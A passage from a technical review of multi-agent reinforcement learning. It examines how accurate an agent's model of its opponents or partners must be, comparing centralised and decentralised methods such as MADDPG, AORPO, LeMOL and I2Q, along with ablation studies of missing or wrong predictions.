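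One likely reason is that many prediction errors do not reduce reward in this task. Suppose the landmark lies diagonally ahead, so the listener can move right or up first without losing time. The real listener moves right first with probability 0.95, but the speaker's model assigns that move a probability of 0.05. The KL divergence is 2.65 nats, more than 500 times the threshold of 0.005 nats that the return bound gives for MADDPG's discount factor of 0.95. Both moves have the same value to the speaker, so the wrong prediction causes no error in its target value. An error that does change the target value may still leave the best message unchanged.

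The agents also share a reward, so the listener gains nothing by being unpredictable. A rival in matching pennies would benefit from the speaker's mistakes.

The test also removed only part of the speaker's access to the listener, because the speaker's model and critic still received the listener's observations, which a decentralised speaker would not have.

Lowe and colleagues did not test an untrained model, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much the predictions contributed. MADDPG's advantage over DDPG on this task might come largely from the agents' access to each other's observations, which the learned-policy version kept. The experiment also used only ten training runs per method. If the success rate is the share of runs that learned the task, as it is elsewhere in the paper, a difference of ten percentage points would be easy to miss.

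No direct replication appears to exist. The closest later result is from Davies and colleagues (2020), who found that a decentralised agent could perform about as well as centralised MADDPG if its opponent model also tracked the opponent's learning.

### Modelled and real opponents in simulated play

In their 2021 work on AORPO, Zhang and colleagues compared learned opponent models with real opponents. An agent simulating play can get its opponents' actions from its learned models throughout, from the real opponents throughout, or from AORPO's adaptive mixture of the two.

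The comparison used cooperative navigation, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. To measure how far a simulation departs from real play, they calculated the compounding error

$$\epsilon_c=\frac1h\sum_{i=1}^{h}\|s_i-\hat s_i\|^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the real state after $i$ steps, $\hat s_i$ is the simulated one, and $h$ is the number of steps. They plotted the results without printing the values, but the order is clear.

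| Opponents' actions in simulation | Compounding error | Queries to real opponents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from models | Highest | None | Lower |
| Adaptive mixture | Intermediate | Some | As high as with real opponents |
| All from real opponents | Lowest | Most | High |

Learned models could therefore replace many of the real responses, but replacing all of them reduced the reward. Even when an agent uses both, most responses can come from the models. Suppose a simulation lasts six steps, the longest in the standard settings for this task, and an agent's models of its two opponents have errors of 0.20 and 0.25. The agent uses the first model for all six steps and the second for four. It asks the second opponent for its real action in the remaining two steps, so the models supply 10 of the 12 opponent actions.

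In the speaker and listener task, each agent has only one opponent, so AORPO used a model of that opponent for every simulated step. It matched the final performance of methods without simulated play in fewer real episodes. The agents still played together in the real episodes, which supplied fresh data for the models.

Zhang and colleagues also used this task to compare simulations that start with the real partner's responses and simulations that start with modelled ones. Starting with the real partner's responses reduced compounding error only in simulations longer than about 15 steps. Their standard simulations ran for at most 10 steps, which helps explain why starting with the models did no harm.

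For the competitive tasks, the table shows the agents' reward minus the adversaries' reward, so higher scores are better for the agents. The two baselines are MADDPG and MASAC. MASAC is a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, which rewards random behaviour as well as high returns. The model-based methods are AORPO, which builds on MASAC, and AORDPG, which applies the same approach to MADDPG.

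| Task and baseline | Both sides use the baseline | Only agents use the model-based method | Only adversaries use it | Both sides use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away, MADDPG | 40.60 | 47.72 | 10.93 | 13.12 |
| Physical deception, MADDPG | −8.75 | −5.91 | −10.75 | −7.73 |
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | −26.53 | −19.83 | −52.89 | −25.04 |
| Keep-away, MASAC | −6.68 | −6.28 | −8.31 | −7.65 |
| Physical deception, MASAC | 19.64 | 32.49 | 16.36 | 20.89 |
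| Predator-prey, MASAC | −74.93 | −25.69 | −47.79 | −45.70 |

Keep-away is the most relevant task because it has one agent and one adversary. Agents could query only their teammates, so in simulated play each side relied entirely on its model of the other. Either side still did better when it switched from MADDPG to AORPO, the model-based method. Across the whole table, a switch by one side improved that side's result in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is predator-prey with a MASAC prey, where the predators did worse after switching to AORPO.

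These scores compare whole methods, though, not just opponent models. The model-based agents also learned the environment's dynamics and made 20 policy updates per real step, using extra data from simulation. That extra training could outweigh the harm from a poor opponent model. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models in advance on play from methods without simulation, and they assume each agent sees the full state. A decentralised agent with a partial view would have less information for its predictions.

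The number of training runs is also uncertain. The paper reports five random seeds for the main cooperative results, but its appendix reports ten. For the competitive scores, the paper reports 30 evaluations with different seeds.

### Fully decentralised MADDPG

Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, removed the other agents' observations as well as their policies. Each agent stores its own observations and rewards and everyone's actions. To fill the gap in the target, it uses a "surrogate policy", a single network that chooses an action for every agent from its own observation. With two agents, agent 1's target is

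$$y=r_1+\gamma\,\bar Q_1(o_1',\hat a_1',\hat a_2'),\qquad(\hat a_1',\hat a_2')=\bar\mu_1(o_1').$$

When agent 1 acts, it carries out its own part of this joint action and ignores the rest.

Agent 1 trains both of the surrogate's outputs to increase $Q_1$, so $\hat a_2'$ is a partner action chosen to benefit agent 1. The partner's observed actions train the critic but are never used as labels for the surrogate, so the surrogate is not a behaviour clone. PR2 also predicts from agent 1's own values, but it predicts a distribution over responses instead of a single action.

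This can leave two agents with incompatible plans. Suppose they have to cover landmarks A and B. Each may plan to take A and leave B to the other. Both then go to A, yet each computes its targets as if the other were going to B. Seeing the other go to A does not correct either agent's prediction, because B is still where each would like the other to go.

Bolliger and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by letting agents send each other their critics' parameters during training. One version regularly replaces each critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Another adds a penalty to the critic's loss when its parameters differ from its neighbours'. The agents do not share policies, observations or rewards, and they do not communicate after training. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) notes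 that a separate literature uses "decentralised" for networked methods like these, in which neighbours exchange parameters or gradients. Rivals would have little reason to share parameters, and in the tasks with an adversary only teammates were meant to do so.

The researchers compared both versions, and one with no communication, with centralised MADDPG on cooperative navigation.

| Number of agents | Result |
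|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | MADDPG reached a higher final score |
| 4 or 5 | All methods reached about the same score, and MADDPG took longer |
| 10 | MADDPG and the version that averages critics were unstable, while the other two remained stable |

Bolliger and colleagues watched the agents play and found that only teams of two or three had learned effective policies. In those teams, having the real policies and observations still helped. With four and five agents, the decentralised methods scored as well as training with this information, but the teams had not really learned the task, so the equal scores are weak evidence that decentralised methods catch up as the number of agents grows. The ten-agent comparison is weaker still, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it and MADDPG was still improving when training stopped.

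Sharing critic parameters did not improve on the version with no communication. When the researchers increased the weight on other agents' parameters from 0.001 to 0.05, averaging became unstable with three agents and failed to converge with more than three.

In games with an adversary, each agent assumed that its rival wanted to reduce its reward and trained its surrogate on that assumption. No method learned an effective policy in these games, including MADDPG, so the runs provide no evidence about whether a surrogate can replace a rival's policy. Bolliger and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to a weakness in MADDPG itself. However, Lowe and colleagues (2017) reported that two MADDPG agents in a very similar game covered both landmarks about 94% of the time to deceive an adversary. Training length may explain some of the difference. Bolliger and colleagues' longest adversarial run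 lasted 300,000 steps, or 12,000 episodes at the usual length of 25 steps, whereas Lowe and colleagues trained their agents until they converged.

### Agents with no opponent model

An opponent model is only worth learning if the agent does better with it than without one. The difference in performance between MADDPG, which uses the other agents' information, and independent DDPG, which does not, gives a rough idea of how much there is to gain. Lowe and colleagues found a large difference in the speaker and listener task but a much smaller one in cooperative navigation.

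| Cooperative navigation | Average distance from landmarks | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, MADDPG | 1.767 | 0.209 |
| 3 agents, DDPG | 1.858 | 0.375 |
| 6 agents, MADDPG | 3.345 | 1.366 |
| 6 agents, DDPG | 3.350 | 1.585 |

With three agents, MADDPG reduced the distance by only 5% but prevented 44% of the collisions. If a learned model matches real policies on distance, the reason may be that the opponents' policies barely affect distance.

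Some independent learners have beaten centralised ones. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Each agent estimates values from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. PPO limits how far a policy can move in one update. With the paper's clipping setting of 0.2, if an action with probability 0.5 turns out well, the update gives no incentive to raise that probability above 0.6. PPO also trains on recent play instead of a large buffer of old transitions, which avoids much of the damage that outdated data can cause.

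The agents controlled teams of soldiers against the game's built-in AI, so each agent's learning "opponents" were its teammates. The comparison method, MAPPO, uses the same algorithm with a centralised critic.

| StarCraft map | Independent PPO, median win rate | MAPPO, median win rate |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 99.9% |
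| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

Independent PPO also beat QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a value for the whole team, on the three hardest of these maps. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limits on policy and value updates, performance was poor on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same benefit as these limits. The researchers suggest that the limits protect against some forms of non-stationarity, perhaps by blocking very harmful updates. If so, an agent may get some of the benefit of an opponent model just by learning alongside partners that change slowly.

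These results warrant caution because the MAPPO figures come from an early, anonymous paper of September 2020 and may not represent later implementations. The independent agents also shared the parameters of their policy and value networks, so each agent learned from its teammates' experience and all of them used the same policy. Agents that train separately cannot do this, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) treats parameter sharing as a distinct variant of independent PPO.

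**Where independent learning fails.** Independent learners can settle on a poor joint policy when a good one requires both players to change together. Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q* (2022), used this shared-reward game as an example:

| Agent 1's action | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner chooses at random, action 1 gives an average reward of $(8-12-12)/3=-5.33$, and each of the other actions gives $-4$. Agent 1 therefore learns to avoid action 1, and its partner does the same. Independent Q-learning ended up with a reward of 0 instead of 8. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO is prone to the same problem, known as relative overgeneralisation, in a hunting game that penalises failed cooperation.

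Accurate prediction alone would not solve this problem. If the partner plays action 1 with probability $p$, agent 1 expects $20p-12$ from playing action 1 and $-12p$ from playing action 2, so action 1 is better only when $p$ is above 0.375. An agent with a perfect model of a random partner would predict $p=0.33$ and still avoid action 1.

I2Q instead assumes that the partner will make the best response for the team. The three actions are then worth 8, 0 and 0, so both agents choose action 1. Without seeing the partner's actions, each agent learns the value of moving from one state to another, then evaluates each of its own actions by the best next state the action can lead to. Jiang and Lu proved that I2Q reaches the best joint policy in deterministic games with a shared reward and only one best joint policy.

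On 100 random games at each of four lengths, I2Q found the best joint policy, while independent Q-learning did not. The researchers also tested a continuous game with a narrow peak of reward 1, surrounded by a region of reward 0 and then a ring of reward up to 0.3. With two to five agents, independent DDPG always converged to the lower reward, while I2Q reached the peak. When the researchers added random movement nearly half as large as the effect of an action, I2Q no longer always found the peak, but it still did much better than DDPG.

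I2Q's agents did not share parameters, so these results are closer to true decentralised training than those for independent PPO. But Jiang and Lu acknowledge that fully decentralised methods may not perform as well as QMIX on hard StarCraft maps. I2Q also depends on the partner wanting the same outcome, because a rival would not choose the response that is best for agent 1.

Researchers are still developing methods that don't use an explicit opponent model. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* lists several, including RAC, which uses an agent's recent returns to detect changes in other agents' behaviour.

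**Adding a model to an independent learner.** In 2025, Wallace and colleagues compared an agent with no model, agents with models based on local information, and an agent that sees the others' observations and actions. This is a more direct test than the experiments on StarCraft and I2Q's games, which do not directly compare an independent learner with the same learner plus an opponent model. Wallace and colleagues report that their learned model increased returns, but the other agents did not learn.

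Petran and Edelkamp (2026) compared two Q-learning agents, one with an opponent model, in their maze game, where agents compete for food. On a map with scattered food, where an equal share is 3.5 items, the model's benefit depended on the opponent. The table shows how much more food the agent with the model collected when its targets included three steps of real rewards.

| Hand-written opponent | Agent sees 2 squares | Agent sees 5 squares |
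|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food (used in training) | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Chooses food at random | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Heads off agent 1 | 0.12 ± 0.39 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |

The last opponent goes for the food nearest to agent 1. Petran and Edelkamp argue that predicting this opponent's goal adds little because agent 1 already knows its own position and plans.

When the targets included only one step of real rewards, the advantage against the training opponent rose to 1.50 with the wider view, largely because the agent without a model had learned badly. That agent finished training with less than half of an equal share in all three runs. On a map with plentiful food, the model's advantage was at most 0.23 items whenever the agent without a model learned well.

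The opponent model also processes up to 50 earlier observations, and the other agent does not receive all of them. Some of the benefit might therefore come from memory rather than from modelling the opponent. An independent learner with a recurrent network would have been a fairer comparison.

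## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the prediction or remove it

When an agent with an opponent model beats one without, the predictions may not be the reason, because the model can also give the agent extra memory or training data. A more direct test keeps the agent's design the same and changes only the prediction. Researchers have done this by supplying the opponent's true action, leaving the model untrained, blanking its output, or adding errors of a chosen size to its predictions.

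### LeMOL with true, learned and untrained predictions

Davies and colleagues tested LeMOL, whose opponent model tracks the opponent's learning across episodes, in the two-player game Keep-Away. A defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal that only the attacker can identify. The attacker learned throughout using MADDPG. Each version of the defender played 15 full learning trajectories of 61,024 episodes each, about 23 million steps in total.

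| Defender | Training | Source of the predicted action | Policy receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Centralised | None | No |
| Full LeMOL | Both | Model that tracks the attacker's learning | Yes |
| Ablated LeMOL | Both | Model with no memory of earlier episodes | Yes |
| LeMOL with an oracle model | Centralised | The attacker's true action | Yes |
| LeMOL with an untrained model | Both | Model with random weights | Yes |
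| MADDPG with an opponent model | Decentralised | Model with no memory of earlier episodes | No |

The ablated model's memory covers only the current episode. If the defender's observations are the same, the model therefore has to make the same prediction for an attacker that has just started training and for one that has nearly finished.

The full model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and more steadily than the ablated one. The full LeMOL defender outperformed MADDPG when training was centralised, and came close to centralised MADDPG when training was decentralised. The decentralised defender with the untrained model was unstable and played badly. Davies and colleagues conclude that more accurate predictions led to better play, and that a decentralised defender could match centralised MADDPG only if it had the model of the attacker's learning. They present the results as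 learning curves, without final scores or a threshold for how accurate a model has to be.

In the LeMOL experiments, accuracy also mattered more with decentralised training, because LeMOL then uses the prediction in more places. In the centralised version, the prediction is only an extra input to the policy, which can learn to ignore it. In the decentralised version, the prediction also supplies the opponent's action in the critic's target and in the policy gradient, so a wrong prediction distorts learning even if the policy ignores the extra input.

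The oracle gives the defender the attacker's actual choice before the defender moves, so no real opponent model could match it. For example, if the opponent in the matching game goes left with probability 0.6, a model that predicts this probability exactly lets agent 1 match 60% of the time and has a cross-entropy of 0.67 nats. An oracle lets agent 1 match every time and has a cross-entropy of zero. Some of the difference between a learned model and an oracle may therefore be impossible to close. Davies and colleagues also ran the oracle only with centralised training, so we can't tell from their results how well a decentralised defender would learn with perfect predictions in its targets.

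Using an untrained opponent model is different from ignoring the opponent, although Davies and colleagues write that the defender with an untrained model falls back to a single-agent approach. Suppose the opponent in the matching game goes right 80% of the time and agent 1's untrained model always predicts left. The joint-action critic correctly gives left against left a value of 1, so the policy gradient pushes agent 1 towards left, and it ends up matching only 20% of the time. An independent learner that trained on recent play would go right and match 80% of the time.

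The poor result with the untrained model therefore shows that bad predictions hurt performance, but not how much good predictions help. Measuring that would require a decentralised defender whose critic does not use the attacker's action at all, and none of the versions is like this. Comparing the ablated LeMOL defender with MADDPG with an opponent model is also useful because, with decentralised training, they differ only in whether the policy receives the prediction. Davies and colleagues do not discuss this comparison.

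Davies and colleagues measured accuracy by the cross-entropy of the predictions during play, which adds two complications. First, the attacker trains against each defender separately, so it may act more randomly against one than another, which would change the cross-entropy even if the models were equally good. Second, LeMOL uses only the most probable action. Raising the probability of the correct action from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.60 to 0.05 nats, but the defender receives the same prediction.

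The experiment covers one small game and one kind of opponent, and only the defender's training was decentralised. With 15 runs per version, two averages must differ by about 0.7 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance, so versions with "similar" performance could still differ moderately. The LeMOL defender's opponent model also learns from earlier training runs, which MADDPG does not need. The experiment did not test graded levels of noise between the untrained model and the oracle, so it is unclear whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly as predictions get worse.

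### Blanking the predicted destination

Petran and Edelkamp removed the prediction after training. In their maze game, the opponent model gives each square of an 11-by-11 grid a probability of being the opponent's next destination. The Q-network receives these probabilities as a map, alongside its other inputs. The prediction also affects the Q-network's training targets, because the network takes a new map as input when it estimates the value of the next observation.

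The sparse map has seven pieces of food, so an equal share is 3.5. When the targets included three steps of real rewards, agents with the opponent model collected 95% of an equal share if they could see two squares and 99.9% if they could see five. Agents without the model collected 77% and 88%, respectively.

Petran and Edelkamp then replaced the predicted map with zeros, without retraining the agent. With the narrow view, the agent's average fell from 3.33 items to 2.23, below the 2.69 averaged by an agent that never had an opponent model. The table shows the difference in food collected between the agents with and without the model, before and after the map was replaced.

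| Opponent and agent's view | Three-step targets | Three-step, blanked | One-step targets | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food, 2 squares | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Nearest food, 5 squares | 0.41 | −0.07 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Random food, 2 squares | 0.31 | −0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Random food, 5 squares | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Heads off agent 1, 2 squares | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
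| Heads off agent 1, 5 squares | 0.02 | −0.10 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Petran and Edelkamp identify two separate benefits of predicting the opponent's next action. With three-step targets, the agents with and without a prediction model both trained well, and blanking the map of predictions removed the first agent's advantage in five of the six cases. That agent was therefore using the predictions while it played. With one-step targets, the agent without a model often trained badly, and the agent with a model kept an advantage even after its predictions were removed, because training with the model had given it a better Q-network.

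One-step targets are harder to learn from because rewards are rare. If food is 12 steps away, its value has to pass through 12 estimates to reach the current state's estimate, compared with four when each target includes three real rewards. One agent without a model failed completely with one-step targets and the narrow view, and the table's averages for those conditions exclude it. No agent with a model failed this way.

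The opponent that heads off agent 1 shows the difference between the two benefits. Predicting its destination tells agent 1 little, and the model barely helped with three-step targets. With one-step targets, the model's advantage was 0.52 items with the narrow view and 1.13 with the wide one, and most or all of it remained when the prediction was blanked.

The model may have improved training for reasons other than its predictions, such as the extra memory mentioned earlier. Petran and Edelkamp attribute the steadier training to the module as a whole. When they added a map of where each agent estimated the food and its opponent to be, the model gave less of an advantage over the agent without one. Averaged over one-step and three-step targets, the advantage against the opponent used in training fell from 0.96 items to 0.04 with the wide view, and from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrow view. A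 record of positions could therefore provide most of the model's benefit when agent 1 had the wide view, but not when it had the narrow one.

Blanking the map also exaggerates how much the predictions help. The probabilities on the map always added up to 1 during training, so the Q-network was never trained on a map of zeros. As Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge, the drop of 1.10 items therefore reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. The gain of 0.64 over an agent trained without a model is a better estimate of what the model adds. Still, the drop was only 0.48 with the wide view, when the agent could see more for itself, which suggests that lost information accounts for part of the drop. Giving the agent a map from a different episode would be a cleaner test, because the input would look normal but contain the wrong prediction.

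The opponent model may also need to be accurate early in training. Without pre-training, the Q-network learned to ignore the map, so a model that became accurate only later might not help. An agent facing an unfamiliar learner would have no suitable games for pre-training. The pre-training games also included the opponent that picks food at random, so the results against it test whether the Q-network can handle a new opponent, but not whether the opponent model can.

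All the opponents followed fixed programs, and the training labels came from the full state of the game, which a decentralised agent cannot see. Each condition had only three runs. The gain of 0.12 against the opponent that heads off agent 1, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.39 across runs, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a moderate loss.

### Correct, missing and wrong predictions

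*Adaptive Opponent Modeling for Adversarial Co-Training in MARL* (Singh, 2026) is a small study, with three training runs per condition, that distinguishes the effect of a missing prediction from that of a wrong one. Three predators learned to chase one prey, which had a hidden preference for one of four corners in each episode. The prey and the predators trained together, but the prey did not learn during the tests.

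| Information given to the predators | Captures per episode |
|---|---|
| Correct corner | 4.05 |
| None | 2.68 |
| Wrong corner | 1.42 |

The predators that received the wrong corner had always received the correct one in training, so they had no reason to learn to disregard it. Compared with no information, the wrong corner lowered their performance by nearly as much as the correct one raised it.

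If every wrong guess reduced captures by the same amount, predators using a model that predicted the correct corner with probability $a$ would average $4.05a+1.42(1-a)$ captures. This exceeds 2.68, the average for predators with no information, when $a$ is above 0.48. A classifier given the prey's first eight steps identified the corner 74% of the time, which should give 3.37 captures by this formula, but predators that acted on its best guess averaged only 2.56. One likely reason is that the prediction came late, after about a third of the 25-step episode.

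Giving the predators the classifier's probabilities for all four corners raised the average to 2.82 captures. The largest gain came from a planner that simulated the prey's next moves, drawing a corner for each simulation from these probabilities. The planner averaged 4.31 captures, compared with 3.07 when it treated all four corners as equally likely.

Equal probabilities are a fairer way to remove a prediction than a map of zeros, because they are an input the planner can use correctly. However, the planner had an exact simulator and knew how the prey would move for each possible corner, both of which a decentralised agent would have to learn.

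*The Cost of Blind Confidence* also reports that agents can do worse with a flawed opponent model than with none. It proposes SWAP, which chooses between a policy that relies on the opponent model and a cautious policy that does not, based on how well each has performed. SWAP addresses the same problem as the restricted Nash responses described earlier, but it adjusts the agent's reliance on the model during play. The agent did better with the cautious policy when its information was flawed and with the opponent model when the information was reliable.

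The value of a correct prediction also depends on how well the agent plays without it. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models compete against opponents whose policies are computer programs. Each model plays with true information about the opponent's program, with a description inferred from the opponent's behaviour, or with no information. All five models tested won most often with true information and least often with none. But the differences were very small for GPT-5, the strongest model, which already played well without information. Some of the other models hardly improved with practice, so they kept a larger advantage from the information.

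### Errors of a chosen size

*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* systematically varies the accuracy of the prediction in a simplified strategy game, whereas the tests described so far cover a few levels of accuracy at most. The opponent was a fixed program that attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. The researchers gave each of two planning algorithms 100 different models of this opponent, combining ten possible thresholds for attacking with ten for retreating, and ran 2,000 games with each model.

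The planner that evolves sequences of actions benefited from a model only if the model's attack threshold was nine or ten to one. With any lower threshold, the planner did better by assuming that the opponent would never act. Monte Carlo tree search benefited from all 100 models, but less so as the attack threshold moved away from the true value. Errors in the retreat threshold made no clear difference to either planner.

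A separate tournament shows a similar pattern against the same opponent.

| Opponent model | Evolved plans, win rate | Tree search, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| None | 53.2% | 49.6% |
| Random actions | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| A different program, which attacks at three to one | 48.0% | 51.8% |

Each figure comes from 500 games, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The 2,000-game experiments provide stronger evidence.

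The researchers suspected that a wrong model harmed evolved plans more because those plans relied on predictions further into the future, so they shortened the plans from four actions to one. Models with moderately wrong thresholds then did about as well as no model, but very wrong ones still did harm, so plan length explains only part of the difference. Neither planner learns a critic, so the experiment doesn't test how errors spread through a critic's targets.

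In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that play poker and Pokémon. The agents forecast which of several "contexts" they are in, such as the way their opponents are currently adapting, and keep a separate strategy for each. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts with a set probability, performance declined gradually instead of collapsing.

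Their theory leads to a similar expectation. With $m$ contexts, $K$ actions and $L$ wrong forecasts, the bound on an agent's regret is

$$\frac{m\ln K+2L}{\eta}+\eta V,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $V$ measures how much the losses vary within each context. Suppose there are four contexts and five actions, and $V=100$. With the best learning rate, the bound is about 51 with no wrong forecasts, 103 with ten and 186 with forty. Four times as many errors therefore less than double the bound.

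The bound counts every wrong forecast equally, including those that would not change the agent's choice. It also assumes that the agent learns the true context after each round and can therefore update the right strategy. An agent that never learned the true context would both play and update the wrong strategy after a wrong forecast. A context is much less specific than an opponent's next action, so these results do not show what error rate an action model can tolerate.

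### Noise in the opponent's behaviour

Some studies add noise to the opponent's behaviour rather than to the prediction. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) presents LILI, a method that infers another agent's strategy and how it changes between encounters. In one test, the other agent normally moved by a fixed amount after each encounter. The researchers varied this amount randomly, with a standard deviation of up to 100% of its usual size. LILI's rewards fell slightly but stayed much higher than those of an agent that did not model the other's strategy.

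*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced opponents' actions with random ones at probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Win rates rose as the opponents became more random, because they also played worse. At 0.4, the paper's method, LEICA, won 96.4% of games in familiar conditions and MAPPO won 95.6%. This small difference is weak evidence of how well either method handles unpredictability.

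The matching game shows why the two kinds of noise are not interchangeable. Suppose the opponent goes right with probability 0.8, and agent 1 has a perfect model of the opponent and always goes right.

| Change | Opponent goes right | Model's probability of right | Agent 1's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% of the opponent's actions become random, and the model learns this | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
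| The model's probabilities move 40% of the way towards 50–50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 40% of predicted actions become random, and agent 1 copies them | 0.80 | – | 0.68 |

In the second row, agent 1 loses reward although its model is still perfect. In the third, the model is wrong, but agent 1 loses no reward because it still chooses the right action. In the last row, the errors change agent 1's actions and so reduce its reward. So 40% noise can have quite different effects depending on where it enters.

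No published experiment appears to have added different amounts of noise to the predictions in a joint-action critic's targets while both agents were learning. LeMOL would suit such an experiment. Researchers could replace the true action with a random one in 10%, 20% or 40% of predictions, separately for the target, the policy gradient and the policy's input, to see which of the three uses is most sensitive to error.

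### What counts as an accurate prediction

The existing experiments also measure accuracy in ways that are hard to compare.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they measured prediction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Source of the predicted action | Cross-entropy of the attacker's actions |
| Singh | Correct, missing or wrong corner | Share of corners identified correctly |
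| *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* | Assumed attack and retreat thresholds | Distance from the opponent's real thresholds |
| Xia and colleagues | Share of corrupted forecasts | Number of wrong contexts |

Petran and Edelkamp's blanking test compares only rewards, so it does not relate the benefit of the predictions to their accuracy.

A model can predict an opponent's destination well and its next action poorly, or the reverse. If an opponent is heading for food three squares up and three to the right, it has 20 shortest routes, so a model that identifies the destination with certainty may still predict the next move poorly. In a long corridor, the next move is obvious but the destination may not be. An agent racing for the same food mainly needs to know the destination, whereas computing a critic's target requires the opponent's next action.

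With continuous actions, whether a prediction counts as accurate also depends on how close it has to be. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents that move objects together, and noted that small differences in a person's rotation angle or force can change the outcome. A prediction that is close enough when two agents carry a sofa across an open room may be too inaccurate when they turn it in a narrow passage.

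Average accuracy can also hide errors in situations that agent 1 rarely encounters but must evaluate when updating its policy. In one setting of *The Reciprocity Gradient*, ordinary play gave the opponent models too little data about some of the opponent's possible responses. The agent therefore acted at random for 100 episodes before it started to improve its policy, and its later actions included added noise while it collected data. It also trained for longer, with a lower learning rate.

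## When the opponent's actions or private information are not observed

Behaviour cloning uses the opponent's actions as labels, and a joint-action critic takes them as inputs. Neither works if agent 1 sees only the results of those actions. Card games pose a different problem, because agent 1 may see the opponent fold without seeing the cards that led it to fold.

### Separating the rules from the opponent's habits

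Suppose agent 1 plays the matching game without seeing the opponent's choices. It gets a reward of 1 in 80% of the rounds in which it goes left, and in 20% of those in which it goes right. One explanation is that the game rewards matches and the opponent goes left 80% of the time. Another is that the opponent has no influence and the reward is random, with a probability of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. As long as the opponent's policy stays the same, both explanations fit the data equally well, however many rounds agent 1 plays.

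*NashDreamer* calls this problem "policy-physics entanglement". A model trained on such data describes the game as played against one particular opponent, so it becomes wrong as that opponent's policy changes. The paper adds that a strong rival would choose actions that maximise these errors.

If agent 1 already knows the rules, it can sometimes work out the opponent's action from the outcome. This requires different opponent actions to have different effects:

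$$P(\cdot\mid s,a_1,a_2)\neq P(\cdot\mid s,a_1,a_2')\quad\text{whenever } a_2\neq a_2'.$$

In the matching game, agent 1 can infer from its reward which way the opponent went. But if the opponent could also choose "centre", a reward of 0 after agent 1 goes left could mean that the opponent chose either right or centre. Agent 1 does not need to distinguish these actions to predict its reward for going left, which is 0 in both cases, but it does to predict its reward for going right, because going right would match only one of them.

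*NashDreamer* gives the example of Battleship, in which each player hides a fleet on a grid. A model trained only on one player's experience might learn that certain layouts of that player's fleet tended to occur with certain enemy layouts. Against a new opponent, it would predict ships where there are none. A miss would contradict the model's predictions and could make its later plans useless.

### The rock-paper-scissors test

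The researchers tested the argument on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every reward doubles if either player chooses paper. (An appendix names scissors instead, which changes only the labels.) Agent 1's rewards are:

| Agent 1 plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Paper | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 2 | 0 |

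A model that receives both moves can fill in this table from nine rounds, one for each pair of moves. If it receives only agent 1's move, it can learn at most the distribution of rewards in each row, which depends on how the opponent plays. Rock's average reward is −0.33 against an opponent that chooses uniformly, but −0.75 against one that plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

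The researchers trained a centralised and a decentralised version of the same network while both players' policies were also learning. They ran each version 10 times for 1,000 gradient steps. Within 100 steps, both versions learned when the game ends and which moves are legal. Both also learned to predict the observations, although the decentralised version took about 600 steps, compared with 200 for the centralised version. The centralised version's reward error fell to zero, while the decentralised version's rose during training and ended at about 1.0.

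This error is hard to interpret because it measures the difference between the predicted reward and the actual reward in each round, so it includes the opponent's randomness. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40%, paper 20% and scissors 40% of the time, and every move has an average reward of 0. A model that correctly predicted these average rewards would still have a mean error of 0.96. The test therefore shows that the decentralised model could not recover the table of rewards, but it doesn't show that the model's average values would mislead an agent.

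*NashDreamer* concludes that centralised training is mathematically necessary for learning a sound model of the environment, but this is too strong for an agent that sees the opponent's moves after they happen. In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent could fill in the whole payoff table without access to the opponent's network or observations. The decentralised agents of Davies and colleagues see the opponent's moves, but the decentralised model in the test did not.

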